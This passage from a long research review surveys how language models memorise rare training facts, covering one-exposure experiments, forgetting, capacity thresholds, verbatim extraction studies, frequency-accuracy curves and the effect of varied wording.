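Their explanation is based on the two main parts of a transformer layer. Attention gathers information from earlier positions, and the MLP, or feed-forward part, processes the result at each position separately. The researchers took a one-layer model that had forgotten the original sequences after the switch and restored its MLP weights from before the switch. The model again predicted the original sequences better than chance, even though it kept its later attention weights. Specific memories therefore seem to be stored mostly in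 the MLP.

Attention seems to learn a reusable way of identifying sequences. A simple classifier could identify which of 1,000 unfamiliar sequences the model was reading with over 80% accuracy from the output of attention, but with less than 50% accuracy from the output of the MLP. Many attention heads, the units that make up attention, always read from the same positions, so they gave the MLP similar information regardless of how much of the sequence the model had seen. If this explanation is right, the MLP can store a new sequence under a stable label, and a model with more heads can make more distinctive labels.

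After the switch, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some sequences after seeing them once, though the average sequence took longer. Each sequence made up 1/256 of its batch, a far larger share than an obituary gets in pretraining. The researchers recorded when the model first reached the threshold, but not how long it stayed there.

The experiment shows that a network can learn to memorise faster without learning anything about language, but not that this happens with facts in ordinary text, where learning grammar or common phrases may reduce the loss more than storing a date. The test also gave the model the start of a sequence and had it complete the rest, so it measured encoding rather than recall.

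### Do later checkpoints learn faster?

Researchers disagree about whether language models also learn more from each exposure as pretraining continues. Chang and colleagues found no improvement in OLMo between 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, found a decline. They trained OLMo checkpoints further on biomedical abstracts and inserted Chang and colleagues' fictional passages ten times. Later checkpoints gained less on questions about the passages and lost more of their general ability.

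Kim and colleagues attribute this to the models relying more heavily on a smaller set of the MLP's stored vectors as pretraining continued, which made new facts more likely to overwrite old ones. When the researchers amplified the least active half of the vectors in the final model, it learned more and forgot less, which supports the explanation. It still did worse than checkpoints from the middle of training.

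By contrast, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that later checkpoints of Pythia, another family of open models, memorised longer stretches of inserted text after 20 to 40 exposures, even when the words were shuffled. But their latest checkpoint had read only about 160 billion tokens, slightly fewer than the earliest OLMo checkpoint that Chang and colleagues tested. Both results can be right if models' ability to store text improves early in pretraining and then levels off or declines. Consistent with this, Chang and colleagues saw much less stable learning in their 1-billion-parameter model at the earliest checkpoint than at later ones. Testing single exposures throughout one model's pretraining would settle the question, but no one has done this.

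Model size may also affect memorisation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) found that signs of memorising recent data weakened over the course of training in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, but remained clear to the end in the 1-billion-parameter model.

*Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the Pythia models, found that a sequence's position in the training data didn't affect its chance of being memorised by the end of training. But *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) found that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model kept accumulating memorised text late in training, and that neither more data nor more repetition could explain this alone.

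Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, conclude instead that most of the machinery for memorising forms early. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they compared sequences that the final model could reproduce with similar ones that it couldn't. Among sequences with five copies or fewer, the two groups had already separated by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. The model could have read at most about one in thirty of these sequences by then, so the early gap must come mostly from near-copies or from text that was easier to predict anyway. This weakens the gap as evidence about memory.

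Eichin and colleagues estimated how training updates on other text would affect each memorised sequence. These updates kept eroding heavily repeated sequences, so the model needed repeated exposures to keep them, but had almost no effect on rare sequences on average. A rare sequence may therefore survive if the model happens to store it where later training rarely interferes. Other updates also caused less forgetting in larger models, though the researchers didn't find that larger models memorised faster. They studied only 32 sequences of each kind, chosen because the final model had kept them, so the results can't show how often rare sequences survive this way.

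### Competition for space

A model may not learn a fact even after many exposures if its weights are better used for other text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed synthetic biographies of 320,000 people into web text and trained a 70-million-parameter model. When biographies made up 25% of the training text or less, the model could complete almost none of the facts in them. Above 30%, its accuracy climbed steadily. For a 410-million-parameter model trained with four times as many biographies, accuracy rose from almost zero when biographies made up 30% of the text to 80% when they made up 40%.

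When biographies made up 20% of the text, the smaller model's accuracy stayed near zero even after Gu and colleagues trained it for 16 times as long and it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

The researchers compare a model to someone packing a knapsack, who has limited space and takes whatever is worth most for its size. Storing one bit of a fact lowers the average loss in proportion to how often that fact comes up. Storing one more bit about web text in general also lowers the loss, but by less and less as the model grows, because a larger model has already stored the most useful patterns. A fact earns its place only when its frequency exceeds the value of the next bit of web text. If the loss on web text falls as *M*^−*α*, where *M* is the model's capacity, the threshold is

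minimum frequency ∝ 1 / *M*^(*α* + 1)

In a separate test with biographies of varying frequency, the measured exponent was 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts about 14 times as rare. Gu and colleagues found a similar trend on PopQA in three families of released models, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency.

Under this theory, a model may learn more facts if developers remove some of them, because each remaining fact then takes up a larger share of the training text. The researchers tested this by halving a collection of real Wikipedia biographies while keeping its share of the training text the same, and the model learned four times as many facts.

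Facts seen only once are probably too rare to meet these thresholds. The mixing ratios imply that the 410-million-parameter model needed each biography to appear about once every 300 to 400 million tokens. A fact stated once in 15 trillion tokens is tens of thousands of times rarer. Larger models have lower thresholds, but the theory assumes that training continues until the model makes the best possible use of its capacity, and one exposure isn't enough for that.

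The threshold is probably less sharp in real corpora, because facts vary in frequency and difficulty. The theory predicts that a model stores nothing about facts below the threshold, but Banaei and colleagues measured a small trace from a single exposure. Forgetting between exposures could produce a similar threshold, and these experiments don't fully distinguish between the two explanations.

### When fitting one example pays

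Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that ignoring rare facts can be a mistake, even though they are worth so little. The theorem concerns classification, such as labelling photographs of birds. Feldman models the data as a mixture of many small groups, such as one species seen from one angle, whose frequencies have a long tail. In a sample of *n* examples, many groups will appear exactly once.

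Some of these groups are so rare that they will almost never come up again. Others have a frequency of around 1/*n* and probably will. From a single example, the learner can't tell which is which, so to do well on the groups that return, it has to fit them all. In simplified form, the theorem is

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + *τ*₁ × (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong)

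Here *τ*₁ is the average true frequency of a group that appears once in the sample (it is unrelated to the forgetting time *τ*). Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/*n* to its error. With ten classes, a learner that merely guesses the labels of singletons has about 7 percentage points more error than the best possible learner, whose error is about 15%.

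The proof assumes that the learner doesn't know how common each group is and can't work out a singleton's label from the other examples. It also assumes that fitting one example improves predictions for the rest of its group, and that the example's label is more likely to be right than any alternative. A substantial share of the data must also come from groups with frequencies near 1/*n*, which isn't true of all long-tailed data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a later information-theoretic proof of a similar result and cautions that it may not extend to typical datasets.

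Varnham's birth date meets some of these conditions. It can't be inferred from anything else in the corpus, and there is no way to tell during training whether anyone will ask about her. The assumption that one example helps with the rest of its group is less certain to hold, because a model can encode the date and still fail to recall it.

Feldman also compares the learner with the best possible one, which has unlimited capacity. A language model trained on trillions of tokens can't fit every singleton, and the knapsack argument implies that it should use its limited capacity for more frequent facts first. According to the theorem, each singleton it leaves out still adds error about equal to the chance that the fact comes up again.

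## Whether text seen once can be reproduced word for word

A model that had stored all of Varnham's obituary could continue it word for word from the first line. This verbatim memorisation requires a much larger rise in probability than the small one a single exposure produces. Some researchers report it for text that appears only once in the training data, while others argue that these cases have another explanation. The two sides often mean different things by "once" and "reproduce".

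### Documents, readings and prompts

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *k*-eidetic memorisation, after eidetic (photographic) memory. A string is *k*-eidetic memorised if some prompt makes the model output it and it appears in at most *k* training documents. The researchers generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out 1,800 that looked like copies. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that 604 contained verbatim training text. Some of this text, including a long random identifier, appeared in only one training document, making it 1-eidetic memorised.

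A string can appear in only one document and still occur many times in training. Carlini and colleagues list nine random-looking strings that were each found in a single document, which repeats the string between 10 and 311 times. GPT-2 was trained for about 12 epochs, so even the least repeated of these strings occurred about 120 times in training. Another page listed Reddit links, some far more often than others. The largest GPT-2 model could produce every tested link that appeared on the page at least 33 times, or about 400 times over 12 epochs, but none of the three that appeared 17 times or fewer.

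*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* defines a string as extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model outputs it when given the *k* tokens that come before it in the training data. The model must use greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. The string can occur any number of times in the training data. In a test set weighted towards repeated text, a 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

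Other researchers let the model sample, which means drawing each token at random according to its probability. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) therefore defines extraction relative to a particular decoding method. The choice can reverse a result, as two invented 32-token passages show:

| Probabilities of the correct tokens | Average loss per token | Greedy decoding | Chance that one sample is an exact copy |
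|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 at 0.55 | 0.60 | Exact copy | 1 in 200 million |
| 31 at 0.99; one at 0.30, behind a wrong token at 0.40 | 0.05 | One token wrong | 22% |

The model predicts the second passage far better, but only the first passes the greedy test.

### What one exposure can do

To test single exposures, Huang and colleagues took Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, saved after 80,000 training steps, and trained them for another 200. They inserted into the first batch a 224-token passage from a text published after the training corpus was collected. They had checked that no passage shared more than 50 characters in a row with the corpus. Every ten steps, they prompted the model with pieces of the passage and recorded the longest exact continuation under greedy decoding. They ran the experiment with 16 passages, and again with each passage's tokens shuffled.

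The matches were longest 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because of momentum in the optimiser. With 128 sequences per batch, the larger model's best match averaged 12 tokens, plus or minus 3.7. Matches were longer with smaller batches. For shuffled text, both models matched only about five tokens at every batch size.

The experiment made memorisation easier than it is in pretraining. The learning rate was about twice Pythia's at that stage, and the researchers restarted the optimiser, which gives the first few batches an unusually large effect. The passage also made up about 70 times as large a share of its batch as it would have in a real Pythia batch, which contains 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The model may also have predicted some of the 12 tokens without having memorised them. In a related test on a 160-million-parameter model, a control model that had never been trained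 on the inserted passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens counted as memorised.

Twelve tokens can hold a birth date or a phone number, but not a paragraph. The digits are hard to predict from the words around them, so the result for shuffled text may be a better guide to whether a model can reproduce them. A model can memorise a sequence after seeing it once if the sequence has enough influence on an update, as Nguyen and colleagues found with random bits.

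### Why rare text can look memorised

Finished models do sometimes reproduce rare text. Huang and colleagues drew a million sequences from the Pile and found that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could reproduce at least 32 tokens in a row from about 9,000 of them, or 0.9%. They took 2,500 of these and estimated how common each one was. About 94% occurred at least once per 5 million training sequences, which is roughly 20 times in the whole corpus. The researchers sorted the other 6%, or about 150 sequences, by hand:

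| Pattern | Share | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Standard text whose variable details are usually in the prompt | Program code that reuses a name from the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | Text that also exists with different spacing, punctuation or wording | Verses from a psalm |
| Induction | 17% | A sequence or repetition that the prompt has already begun | Rows of numbers that rise by one |
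| Composition | 8% | Common phrases combined by a rule visible in the prompt | Enzyme abbreviations followed by their full names |

Huang and colleagues print examples that an exact search finds only once or twice in the training data. But a checkpoint saved before the model reached the sequence could already produce it, or something very close, so the model can't have learned the text from that exposure.

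A model may also need to store only the tokens in a passage that it can't predict from its general knowledge of language. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the model's internal state at one point in the prompt with its state from a random text, then checked whether the next token changed. Many tokens in memorised passages didn't depend on the prompt that triggered the passage. A closing bracket, for example, depended on the opening one, and an object depended on its verb.

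Deleting a text from the training data and retraining tests more directly whether a model must see the text to reproduce it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete from the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. The surviving completions mostly came from near-copies, shorter fragments of the same text, or predictable patterns such as counting.

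Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-copy test while retraining a small OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens. They removed 1,000 passages that the original model could complete from the training data, and the new model still completed 74.4% of them. The examples they print are a software licence and promotional text from a genealogy website, both kinds of text that websites reuse with small changes.

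Both experiments started with passages that a model could already complete, so the 40% and 74.4% rates don't apply to ordinary text. The experiments do show that a model can complete a passage word for word when the training data contains no exact copy. Finding only one exact copy in the training data therefore can't prove that the model learned the passage from that copy.

### A benchmark of text that occurs once

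The strongest apparent evidence that a model can copy text it has seen only once comes from Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. They used 1,000 passages from a public extraction challenge, each 100 tokens long and found exactly once in the Pile. They gave the first 50 tokens of each to GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model trained on the Pile, sampled 20 continuations, and kept the one with the highest probability under the model. It matched the real ending exactly for 38.8% to 50.7% of the passages, depending on the sampling method.

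The passages in the challenge are almost certainly much easier to extract than typical text that occurs once. In Huang and colleagues' random sample, a larger model reproduced only 0.9% of sequences, and only about 6% of those were rare, so about one sequence in 2,000 was both rare and reproducible. The two tests differ in decoding method and passage length, but not by enough to explain such a large gap.

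Near-copies could explain much of the result. The benchmark requires only that the full 100-token sequence occur once, so the same 50-token ending could also appear after a different opening. Researchers would have to delete these passages and retrain the model, as Liu and colleagues did with theirs, to find out how many of the completions depend on the single exact copy. The result still shows that text with only one exact copy in the training data can be extracted, so a count of one doesn't guarantee privacy.

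### Lower loss without copying

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, measured loss instead of exact copies. They added a second term to the usual training loss, calculated after sharpening the model's probabilities so that the most probable tokens become even more probable. A setting called *α* controls the mix:

training loss = (1 − *α*) × standard loss + *α* × sharpened loss

The standard loss on the endings of natural passages that occur once in the corpus fell from 3.42 for a model trained with *α* = 0 to 3.18 at 0.3 and 2.94 at 0.6. If these are averages per token, as seems likely, the probability of a typical correct token rose from 3.3% to 5.3%, which is still so low that the model would almost never reproduce a whole ending.

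The new objective may have lowered the loss by making the model better at predicting text in general, rather than by improving its memory. Zhang and Emami's comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include unseen passages. In another test, they did compare inserted text with unseen text, using perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity was higher on the unseen text, but the gap shrank from 5.70 to 0.58 as *α* rose from 0 to 1. They interpret the smaller gap as stronger memorisation, but better memory of the inserted text should widen it.

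This corpus may also contain near-copies, because it was deduplicated only by whole documents. Some of the models started from existing weights, so they may have already been trained on the same passages.

### Controlled repetition from 1 to 128 exposures

von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, controlled the number of exposures from the start. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models for one epoch on about 103 billion tokens, roughly 5% of which came from books. They divided the book excerpts into 12 groups of 2,810 and gave each group a fixed number of exposures between 1 and 128. Beforehand, they removed duplicates and excerpts that a model trained only on web text already seemed to know. They also balanced the groups so that no group was easier to predict than another.

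One model trained on the excerpts in their normal order. The other used fill-in-the-middle training, common for coding models, which moves a section from the middle of a text to the end so that the model learns to fill gaps. The split points changed with each repeat of an excerpt, so the second model did not keep seeing the same arrangement.

The researchers gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated the probability that sampling would produce the next 32 exactly. They called a passage extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 81% per token. Across all 12 groups, 3,279 of about 337,000 test passages (1.0%) were extractable from the ordinary model and 2,230 (0.7%) from the fill-in-the-middle model. These totals include passages with up to 128 exposures. Like Huang and colleagues, von Arx and Dieudonné conclude that extraction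 requires substantial repetition. Biderman and colleagues conclude the same from the Hubble models, whose inserted texts had up to 256 copies.

The totals are low partly because most test passages came from random points in the excerpts, and passages at the beginning were much easier to extract. The choice of measure affected which model appeared to memorise more. The ordinary model produced more exact 32-token copies overall, but the fill-in-the-middle model's output overlapped slightly more with the original text on average. At 128 exposures, the fill-in-the-middle model also produced more exact copies.

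### Recited and recollected text

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* divides memorised text into three categories. Recited text has more than five copies in the training data, recollected text has five or fewer, and reconstructed text follows a pattern that the model can continue. Recollected text comes closest to one-shot memorisation, although a recollected passage may have appeared five times.

Eichin and colleagues used these categories in their study of Pythia. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 by greedy decoding. They removed code and passages with repeating patterns, which should exclude many of the template and induction cases that Huang and colleagues found. A familiar verse or legal quotation with unusual punctuation could still be counted as rare.

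For each passage, Eichin and colleagues compared the weight change that training on it would cause with the direction that would lower the model's loss on it. An alignment of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. Alignment averaged about 0.25 for recollected passages, 0.3 to 0.4 for recited ones, and 0.18 for similar passages that the final model couldn't reproduce. Training on a recollected passage once may therefore be unusually effective, which would help explain how a model memorises it from so few copies. But recollected passages pulled ahead so early in training that near-copies or ordinary prediction probably helped too.

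The study also found a weakness in the greedy test. The researchers couldn't reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages that an earlier dataset listed as memorised. A passage fails the test if even one token is wrong, and they suspect that small numerical differences between computer set-ups changed a few tokens.

### Which findings conflict

Seeing a passage once can lower a model's loss on it and still rarely lead to a copy. The average reduction in loss that Banaei and colleagues measured, 0.0221 per token, would roughly double the probability of a 32-token passage. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.2, the whole passage starts at about 4 in 10²³, and doubling that makes no practical difference. But a passage close to standard wording might rise from 0.06% to 0.12%, enough to count as extractable under von Arx and Dieudonné's threshold, even though the model had learned nearly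 all of it from other text.

Whether a test can detect that a model saw a text once also depends on what the test compares. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that a standard loss-based test couldn't distinguish ordinary text seen once from unseen text. Banaei and colleagues could detect the difference because they compared two nearly identical training runs.

The findings conflict on whether one exposure is enough for a model to copy a long passage. If the GPT-Neo completions came from single exposures, a 1.3-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce 50 tokens in pretraining, while a model five times as large reproduced about 12 under easier conditions. The use of sampling instead of greedy decoding is unlikely to explain the difference. The injection experiments are better evidence, because the researchers knew how many copies the model had read and had screened for other copies. They suggest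 that models of this size rarely, if ever, learn to copy a long passage from one exposure in ordinary pretraining. But the largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and larger models store more from each exposure, so the result may differ for the largest models now in use.

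## How accuracy rises with the number of mentions

A model can give Edith Varnham's birth date without reproducing a sentence from her obituary, so answering questions is an easier test than verbatim copying. Researchers often report the results as a frequency curve, which plots the share of questions a model answers correctly against the number of times its training data mentions the facts. The curves generally rise, but they are least reliable for facts with few or no mentions, where guessing accounts for much of the accuracy.

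### Building a frequency curve

Kandpal and colleagues established the usual method for this work, using questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard test sets. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its main entity and its answer. They then sorted the questions into bins (1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100, and so on) and calculated accuracy in each bin.

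BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions that had about ten relevant training documents and more than 55% of those that had 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter model in the same family. The GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

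The relevant count is the number of documents that mention both the question's entity and the answer's. The number that mention only the question's entity, or only the answer's, also predicts accuracy overall, but that is because famous names tend to appear together. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither single-entity count predicted accuracy. Even if a city appears on millions of pages, its rarely stated facts don't seem to be any easier to recall.

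In the retraining test that linked these documents to higher accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues deleted about 30% of the corpus to remove all the relevant documents for 100 questions from each bin. The second model therefore trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain part of its drop in accuracy.

To estimate how much larger models could help, the researchers plotted BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size. The points fell almost exactly on a straight line. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, about six million times as many as BLOOM-176B has. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 10¹⁵. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, because the tested models span only a 300-fold range of sizes, but accuracy on these questions clearly rises slowly with model size.

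### Popularity and model size

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used monthly Wikipedia page views instead of document counts. Page views are easy to collect and work even for models whose training data is secret. The paper introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 15%, a 20-billion-parameter model 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 davinci-003 19%.

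Mallen et al. and Kandpal et al. both found that larger models do better on rare facts, but that the improvement is so slow that no practical model would reach high accuracy through size alone. Their conclusions differ more than their results do, with Mallen et al. concluding that scaling mainly improves memory for popular facts and Kandpal et al. calling it highly beneficial for rare ones.

PopQA also contains few truly rare names. The researchers wanted enough popular subjects, so they counted each subject's names in an 800-megabyte sample of C4, a 305-gigabyte web corpus. They kept a fact only if

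count > exp(8*R* − 6)

where *R* is a random number between 0 and 1. A count of eight or more always passes, and a count of zero never does. A name that appears once in the whole of C4 had only about one chance in 380 of being in the sample. Even the lowest scores on PopQA therefore say little about people like Varnham.

### What newer models have changed

Badhe and colleagues conclude from their survey that scaling has raised average performance while failures on rare knowledge persist. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested this with 38 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

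quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality. According to the fit, making a model ten times larger helps as much as choosing a topic with about 1,600 times as many works.

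DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the school dropout topic. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, so the estimate is rough.

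The contrast between those two topics is also unusual for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Across all 24 topics, the rank correlation between its quality and topic size was only 0.02, compared with a median of 0.55 for all 38 models. Smith and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since the model's average score was already 0.847. Strong models may have largely closed the gap between common and uncommon topics, at least when they can choose which references to give.

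The papers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model can recall less famous papers, but these are still far better known than a fact that appears in only one obituary.

### Accuracy per encounter

Christoph and colleagues counted mentions more directly by training their own models. They trained two sizes each of two transformers, GPT-2 and Llama, and two alternative architectures, xLSTM and Mamba2. The models had 172 to 432 million parameters and trained for one epoch on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They correctly answered 79% to 89% of questions about facts with at least 1,024 mentions, and 26% to 33% of questions about facts with fewer. Within each architecture, the larger model did better on the less frequent facts, but size made little consistent difference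 on the frequent ones.

The researchers also divided training into 42 slices. After each slice, they tested the model and counted how often each fact had appeared so far. For facts with few mentions, accuracy at a given count rose early in training and then changed little. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that models don't gain more from each exposure as pretraining continues.

To summarise the results, Christoph and colleagues fitted the curve

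accuracy = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + *x*)^*α*

where *x* is the number of mentions and *α* measures how efficiently a model learns from them. The smaller GPT-2 model had the lowest *α*, 0.084, and the larger Llama model had the highest, 0.120. The formula gives these accuracies:

| Mentions counted | GPT-2, 209 million parameters | Llama, 360 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 17% | 19% |
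| 3 | 22% | 25% |
| 10 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 40% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 62% |

The values in the table are estimates from the curve, not measured accuracies. Every model starts at 12% because they all share the constant 0.88. The curve is much too low for frequent facts. These two models scored 83% and 85% on facts with more than 1,024 mentions. The curve may also be inaccurate for rare facts.

Each mention also had more influence than it would in a large training run, because the batches held only about 33,000 tokens, less than a hundredth the size of an OLMo batch.

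### Guessable and unguessable facts

The 12% accuracy at zero mentions is well above the 4.7% that choosing at random would score. Christoph and colleagues used BEAR, a test that Wiland, Ploner and Akbik designed to limit guessing (*BEAR*, 2024). It inserts each possible answer into the same sentence and checks whether the model gives the true version the highest probability. Educated guesses and mentions that the count missed must explain the difference.

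Suppose a model's training data never mentions Varnham. The model can guess from her name that she was born in England, and such guesses might be right 70% of the time. If asked for her birth date, it might guess the right year 2% of the time and the right day of the year once in 365 tries, so it would get the full date about once in 18,000 tries.

Now suppose that one mention lets a model learn 2% of facts of either kind. If *k* is the share it knows and *g* is the chance of guessing the others,

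accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*

For countries, accuracy rises from 70% to 70.6%, a difference that would take tens of thousands of questions to detect reliably. For birth dates, it rises from almost zero to 2%, which a few hundred questions would probably be enough to detect.

The same formula can correct a measured accuracy for guessing:

*k* = (accuracy − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

If the 12% accuracy at zero mentions comes entirely from guessing, the fitted curve implies that these models learned about 6% to 8% of the facts from one mention. The average BEAR question has about 23 possible answers, so this estimate applies to choosing from a list, which is easier than producing a birth date unaided.

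Older tests made guessing easier. In LAMA, an earlier test of factual knowledge, a model could score 72% on the questions about continents by always answering Antarctica. Wiland and colleagues made every answer to a given kind of question equally common. They also removed names that reveal the answer, such as "Apple Watch" in a question about its manufacturer.

PopQA has no such safeguards. Mallen and colleagues noticed that models often answered "red" to questions about colours and did well on questions about countries and sports regardless of the subject's popularity. Accuracy was lower for directors and authors, which are harder to guess, and depended more on popularity. In EntityQuestions, another test set they used, the subject's name can contain the answer, as with the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, whose capital is Marseille. Mallen and colleagues didn't subtract a guessing rate, so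 their 15% to 19% accuracy on the least popular questions can't show how many of those facts the models knew.

### Rare facts and other languages

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo 7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents in the relevant language that mention both of its entities. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the probability of a correct answer correlated at 0.93 with the logarithm of frequency. A model may also answer a question in one language using what it read in another.

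That correlation describes averages across many facts, and frequency is much less useful for predicting individual answers. For each language, Liu and colleagues chose the frequency threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In Arabic, this threshold classified 83% of the facts correctly, but it identified only one of the 210 questions the model answered correctly. Predicting that every answer would be wrong would have been almost as accurate.

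The researchers attribute most of the other 209 correct answers to transfer from English, where the same facts are usually more common. They found such cases in other languages too, from 134 in French to 384 in Catalan. As evidence, they show that the model's representations of a question and its English version were more similar for these questions than for the low-frequency questions it got wrong.

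Guessing may also explain some of these answers, which were concentrated in relations with few possible values, such as continent and religion. The researchers didn't measure how often a model would guess those correctly. "Low-frequency" facts could also appear in thousands of documents, since the threshold was 3,485 in Arabic and 2,506 in Catalan. If a fact is stated only once in the entire corpus, there is no English version that appears more often, so transfer can't make up for its rarity.

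### Popularity, difficulty and miscounting

To check whether questions about rarely mentioned facts are harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at the answers of human annotators, who did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their scores show that these questions were clear but don't show that they were as easy to guess from memory as the others.

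Popularity is hard to separate from the number of mentions because training text refers to popular people by several names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* reports that frequency predicted accuracy in ten open models from three families. When a question used an entity's standard name, the total number of mentions under all names helped predict accuracy even after controlling for mentions of the standard name. Mentions of the standard name added little after controlling for the total.

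Crude measures of frequency can also hide an effect. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names in 100 documents with invented ones and tested how much worse OLMo-3-7B-Think got at answering questions about the text. The drop wasn't clearly larger for documents with more frequent names. But the study averaged the raw counts of all the names in each document, so one very common name could dominate the average. The model could also read the document while answering, so the test depended less on its memory.

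Counting errors matter most for the facts with the fewest mentions, and researchers often remove facts with a count of zero. For the models trained on the Pile, *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* kept only 2,112 of 14,672 facts after dropping those whose subject or name the entity linker never found. Kandpal and colleagues put facts with one document in the same bin as facts with up to ten, so their curve has no separate value for a single mention.

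## Facts that are stored but cannot be recalled

A model that has stored Edith Varnham's birth date may still fail to recall it, because training has linked the date only to the obituary's words and a question may use few of those words. A frequently mentioned fact appears in many wordings, sometimes with the date before the name, and in documents on different subjects. A fact seen only once lacks this variety, so few questions may lead the model to recall it.

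### One wording

Allen-Zhu and Li also used their invented biographies to test the effect of wording. They described each of 100,000 people in six sentences, always in the same order, from birth date to place of work. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the same kinds of question about the other half.

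The model predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. More varied biographies raised the score:

| Biographies for each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
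| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a person's employer from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the probe's accuracy was about 2% until the word just before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. The model had linked the employer to everything that came before it (the name, the birth date, the university and so on), but a question supplies only the name. When the model had trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe could almost always predict the employer before the biography had stated any of the six facts, so the model had linked the employer to the name itself.

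Birth dates were a partial exception. They always came straight after the name, and the model answered 33% of questions about them correctly even with one biography per person. By the same logic, a model should recall Varnham's birth date more easily than a detail from the end of her obituary.

The model read each of these biographies 540 times, always in the same wording, whereas a fact seen only once is neither repeated nor reworded. A larger model that read them 1,350 times also failed. Repetition therefore can't make up for a lack of varied wording, at least in models trained only on these biographies.

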